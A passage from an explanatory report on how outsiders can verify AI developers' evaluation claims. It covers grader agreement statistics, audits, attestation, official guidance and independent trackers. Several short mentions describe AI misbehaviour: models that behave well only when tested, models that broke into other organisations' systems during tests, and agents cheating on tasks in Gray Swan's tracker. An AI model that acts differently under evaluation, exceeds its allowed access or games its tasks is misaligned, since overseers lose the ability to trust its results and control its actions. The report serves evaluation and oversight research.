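Some of those gaps may come from the database. The results are in a shared format called Every Eval Ever. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that the format has room for a model's output on every prompt but lets contributors leave fields blank. A blank field therefore doesn't prove that the developer kept the setting secret.

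A score can pass the first four checks and still not support the developer's claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, even if outsiders exactly reproduced GPT-5.4's lead over physicians on HealthBench Professional, that wouldn't show that patients are better off with the model's advice. To test that, researchers could give clinicians either the model's replies or the physicians' and compare the decisions they make.

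Developers can make this last check easier by stating in advance what the score should measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, recommends defining the quality to be measured, measuring only that quality, and analysing the errors.

### An audit of a 90% agreement claim

Suppose a developer claims that its grader agrees with human raters on 90% of responses. An auditor draws 200 of the 10,000 graded responses at random and has new raters score them by the same rubric, without showing them the grader's verdicts. The raters agree with the grader on 168, or 84%. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 0.026, so the 95% interval is about 79% to 89%. The interval excludes 90%, so the claim fails for these 10,000 responses.

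The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer that chose the 200 responses could pick easy ones. The developer could also replace embarrassing responses before handing over the file. To rule this out, the developer can first publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The auditor chooses the random numbers for the sample only after seeing the published hash.

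The developer may still have measured 90% honestly, perhaps on easier prompts or on responses from an earlier model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US government's standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on all similar questions. The auditor's 84% likewise applies only to the set the sample came from.

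Chance could also explain the gap if the developer's own sample was small. If the 90% came from 200 human labels, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 13 points, so the two results could reflect the same underlying rate. If it came from 2,000 labels, the interval would run from about 1 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the developer reports its sample size.

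Alternatively, the auditor's raters may be stricter than the developer's. The auditor can test this by having its raters score 100 responses that the developer's raters had labelled. If the two groups agree only 85% of the time, 84% agreement with the grader is little evidence against it.

The auditor should also report the direction of the 32 disagreements. As with GDPval's grader, agreement alone doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. If the grader wrongly passed 28 responses and wrongly failed 4, its pass rate on the sample is 12 points too high.

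### What zero violations in 300 responses shows

Suppose the auditor's raters also look for safety violations and find none in 300 random responses. If 1% of responses were violations, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the auditor can't rule out a rate just under 1% with 95% confidence. An assistant that gives a million replies a day would produce nearly 10,000 violations a day at that rate.

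If raters find no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses they rated. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 responses, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. A limit of 0.01% would take 1,000 hours. These figures assume that the raters notice every violation. If they miss one in five, the limit for 300 clean responses rises from about 1% to about 1.2%.

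### Obstacles to checking

If the prompts, responses and labels are private, outsiders can't recompute, rerun or regrade a result. They can still generate responses to their own prompts, but any difference in score could come from the change of prompts.

Nobody can rerun a grader that its provider has withdrawn or replaced, even with all the data. This matters because an update can change the scores drastically, as it did at MagicSchool. A developer can avoid this problem by using a grader with public weights, since anyone can keep a copy.

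Outsiders who rerun an evaluation also can't expect to match its results exactly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises tests of 14 models, with five runs of each task, in which the same agent often got different results under identical conditions.

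An outsider who reruns a grader should run it at least twice to see how much its verdicts vary between runs. If 3% of verdicts change between those runs, a 3% difference from the developer's verdicts is no cause for concern, but a 10% difference suggests that something else has changed.

Outsiders may not have access to the same model the developer tested. Safeguards may differ, as they do between Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and a provider may serve a compressed version that performs worse. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks to find which questions best distinguish models. Changes in the answers to these questions can reveal that a provider has switched models. But without the developer's own results for each question, an outsider can't tell whether the provider's original model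 matched the one the developer tested.

Even access to exactly the right model may not be enough for outsiders to verify the results. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can recognise tests could behave well during an evaluation and differently once people use it. Apollo therefore argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

Developers often grade with their own models, as OpenAI did for some tests in its GPT-6 Astra card. Rerunning those graders would reproduce any bias toward the company's own models, so to detect it, an outsider would have to regrade the responses with human raters or another company's model.

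For some findings, outsiders have nothing to check. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

### Reasons for secrecy

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives three good reasons for developers to withhold some of this material.

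- Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks can contain dangerous information.
- A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would teach attackers to do the same.
- Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having become more capable. ISED thinks that withholding a few questions isn't enough, because developers can generate similar ones from those that are public.

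Developers also want to protect trade secrets and the privacy of users whose conversations appear in a test. Outside evaluators have private test questions to protect, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that running the test on a developer's systems risks exposing them.

None of these reasons prevents a developer from publishing the results of a human check. For each grader, it could report four numbers: how many responses the grader and the human raters both passed, how many both failed, how many only the grader passed, and how many only the humans passed. If the sample was random, readers could use these numbers to calculate sensitivity, specificity and kappa and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction without seeing any prompts. For hazardous tests, ISED recommends describing how the evaluator built and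 validated the dataset, possibly with harmless artificial examples.

### Partial remedies

| Remedy | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The model didn't train on the questions | The questions represent real use, and the grader scores them correctly |
| Secure access for auditors | The developer's private records support its claim | The developer showed the auditor everything relevant |
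| Judge logs | What the grader received and answered for each response | The verdicts are right, and the log is complete |
| Cryptographic attestation | A particular model and test program produced the result | The test, rubric and human labels are sound |

A held-out test works best if someone other than the developer keeps it. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that lets developers volunteer their models for testing on data the developers never see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The first tests cover models that process images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns that such a small set of tests doesn't predict performance in general.

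Secure access lets an auditor inspect confidential material and publish only the conclusions. Key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access by September 2026, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). How much evaluators can verify depends heavily on the terms of that access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time.

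In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the company's, and to disclose any financial ties to the company.

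An auditor can use judge logs, which record each of the grader's inputs and verdicts, to recompute an average and pick out disputed cases. The logs are hard to read when an agent's work runs to hundreds of pages. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, warn that using a language model to analyse such records leaves evaluators many choices that can change the conclusion, which makes the analysis hard to reproduce. Their software links every label to the passage it came from so that a reviewer can check it. In one demonstration, they analysed an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens.

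### Cryptographic attestation

Attestation lets outsiders confirm which program ran without seeing the model or the test. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its data.
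2. The auditor loads both into the sealed environment in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with its model. Neither side sees the other's material.
3. The environment runs the test. It then signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the program and the data.
4. The signed statement goes into a public log.
5. When people later use the model in a similar environment, the hardware compares its hash with the one in the log. This confirms that they are using the tested model.

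The fifth step solves the problem of a released model that differs from the tested one, but only if the developer serves the model from such an environment.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On a graphics processor, the usual hardware for language models, the uncompressed model cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens, ran about 110 times as fast, and scored 58.9% on a multiple-choice test, compared with the prototype's 51.4%. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that graphics processors with built-in security could cut the extra cost to about five times the normal cost. In 2025, however, such a setup couldn't spread one model over several processors, as the largest models require.

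Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several of these systems. Running the test on hardware from different manufacturers would make the result more trustworthy, but it would also make leaks more likely, because an attacker who broke into any one system could steal the model or the test.

The prototype's three tests covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic replies, and none used an LLM as the grader. In an evaluation that did, the grader would also have to run inside the sealed environment. If the test program sent responses to a grader elsewhere, the signed statement would show only the verdicts that grader returned. Even with the grader inside, attestation would prove only which verdicts it gave, and the grader could still pass too many bad responses.

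Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes these as mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly, which anyone can verify without rerunning the computation or seeing the model. The time and memory needed to produce one depend heavily on the type of model and the length of the text. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such method as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

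### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated testing, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST appears not to have issued a final version by early December. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on evaluating uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's ability to do something. Comments on that draft are open until February 22.

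According to Princeton University's comment, the January draft advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results would let outsiders recompute the averages, and transcripts would let them regrade the responses.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a requirement for any meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In a test of customer-service agents, for example, they found from transcripts that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores didn't reveal. They also found errors in the answer key. When they removed the affected tasks, nearly every agent was better at predicting its own success than it had seemed.

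The international network published its guidance in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guidance makes several recommendations for evaluations that use an LLM grader:

- Compare the grader's scores with human judgments on a representative sample.
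- Consider using several graders or rubrics, and methods such as prediction-powered inference.
- Keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's, and record the model version, provider, program version and settings.
- Report the uncertainty of the results.

The records would give an outsider most of what an audit requires, if the evaluator shared them. But the International Network sets no minimum number of human labels and no acceptable level of agreement. Its guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes attempts to break safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's comparison of misaligned actions.

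For evaluations of all kinds, ISED asks evaluators to disclose the grader's prompt and model version, the instructions for human raters, how far people checked the automated scores, and any ties to the developer. The GPT-6 Astra card doesn't meet this standard for its safety, factuality and health scores because it doesn't state which grader produced them.

### Legal requirements

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a footnote in the international network's guidance, the code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result isn't a product of flaws in the test) and external validity (the result also holds in real conditions). Evaluating a grader against human labels would be a natural way to support internal validity.

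It is less clear whether outsiders can reproduce an evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. A developer could repeat an evaluation internally, get the same result and call it reproducible, even if outside evaluators lacked the access to repeat it themselves.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. Its law, SB 315, requires them annually from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a developer's records could recompute its average scores and have new raters score a random sample of responses. But an audit that checks only whether the company followed its own safety framework might not include any regrading.

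The Illinois audits are unlikely to cover ordinary helpfulness scores or companies such as MagicSchool that build products on other developers' models. A yearly audit can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 about two months apart, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Outside evaluations so far

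Outsiders have carried out several of the five checks, mostly on public benchmarks. *Does the Citation Matter?* reran HealthBench's grader and closely reproduced its agreement with physicians, and Norman and colleagues regraded the old MT-Bench comparisons with other models. Both were possible because the benchmarks' developers had released the responses and the human ratings.

For new models, outsiders usually generate new responses. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests and graders, so the exercise showed how the models behaved under a rival's methods but didn't recheck the scores either company had published about itself. The companies switched off some of their safeguards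 for the tests, so the results don't apply directly to the products people were using. Neither company controlled the other's verdicts, but as competitors both had a stake in the results.

The security company Gray Swan does something similar on a continuing basis. In December 2026, it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The tracker provides independent evidence from new responses. But because it uses Gray Swan's own scenarios and scoring, it can't confirm OpenAI's claim that Astra takes half as many seriously misaligned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol.

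The small number of scenarios also limits what readers can conclude from the rates. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. Claude Fable's 4.1% could therefore come from cheating in a single scenario or from a slight tendency to cheat in all of them. The difference between Fable and Grok is far too large for one scenario to explain.

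Organisations rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts or settings may explain many of these differences, but so many settings are missing from the records that readers often can't tell.
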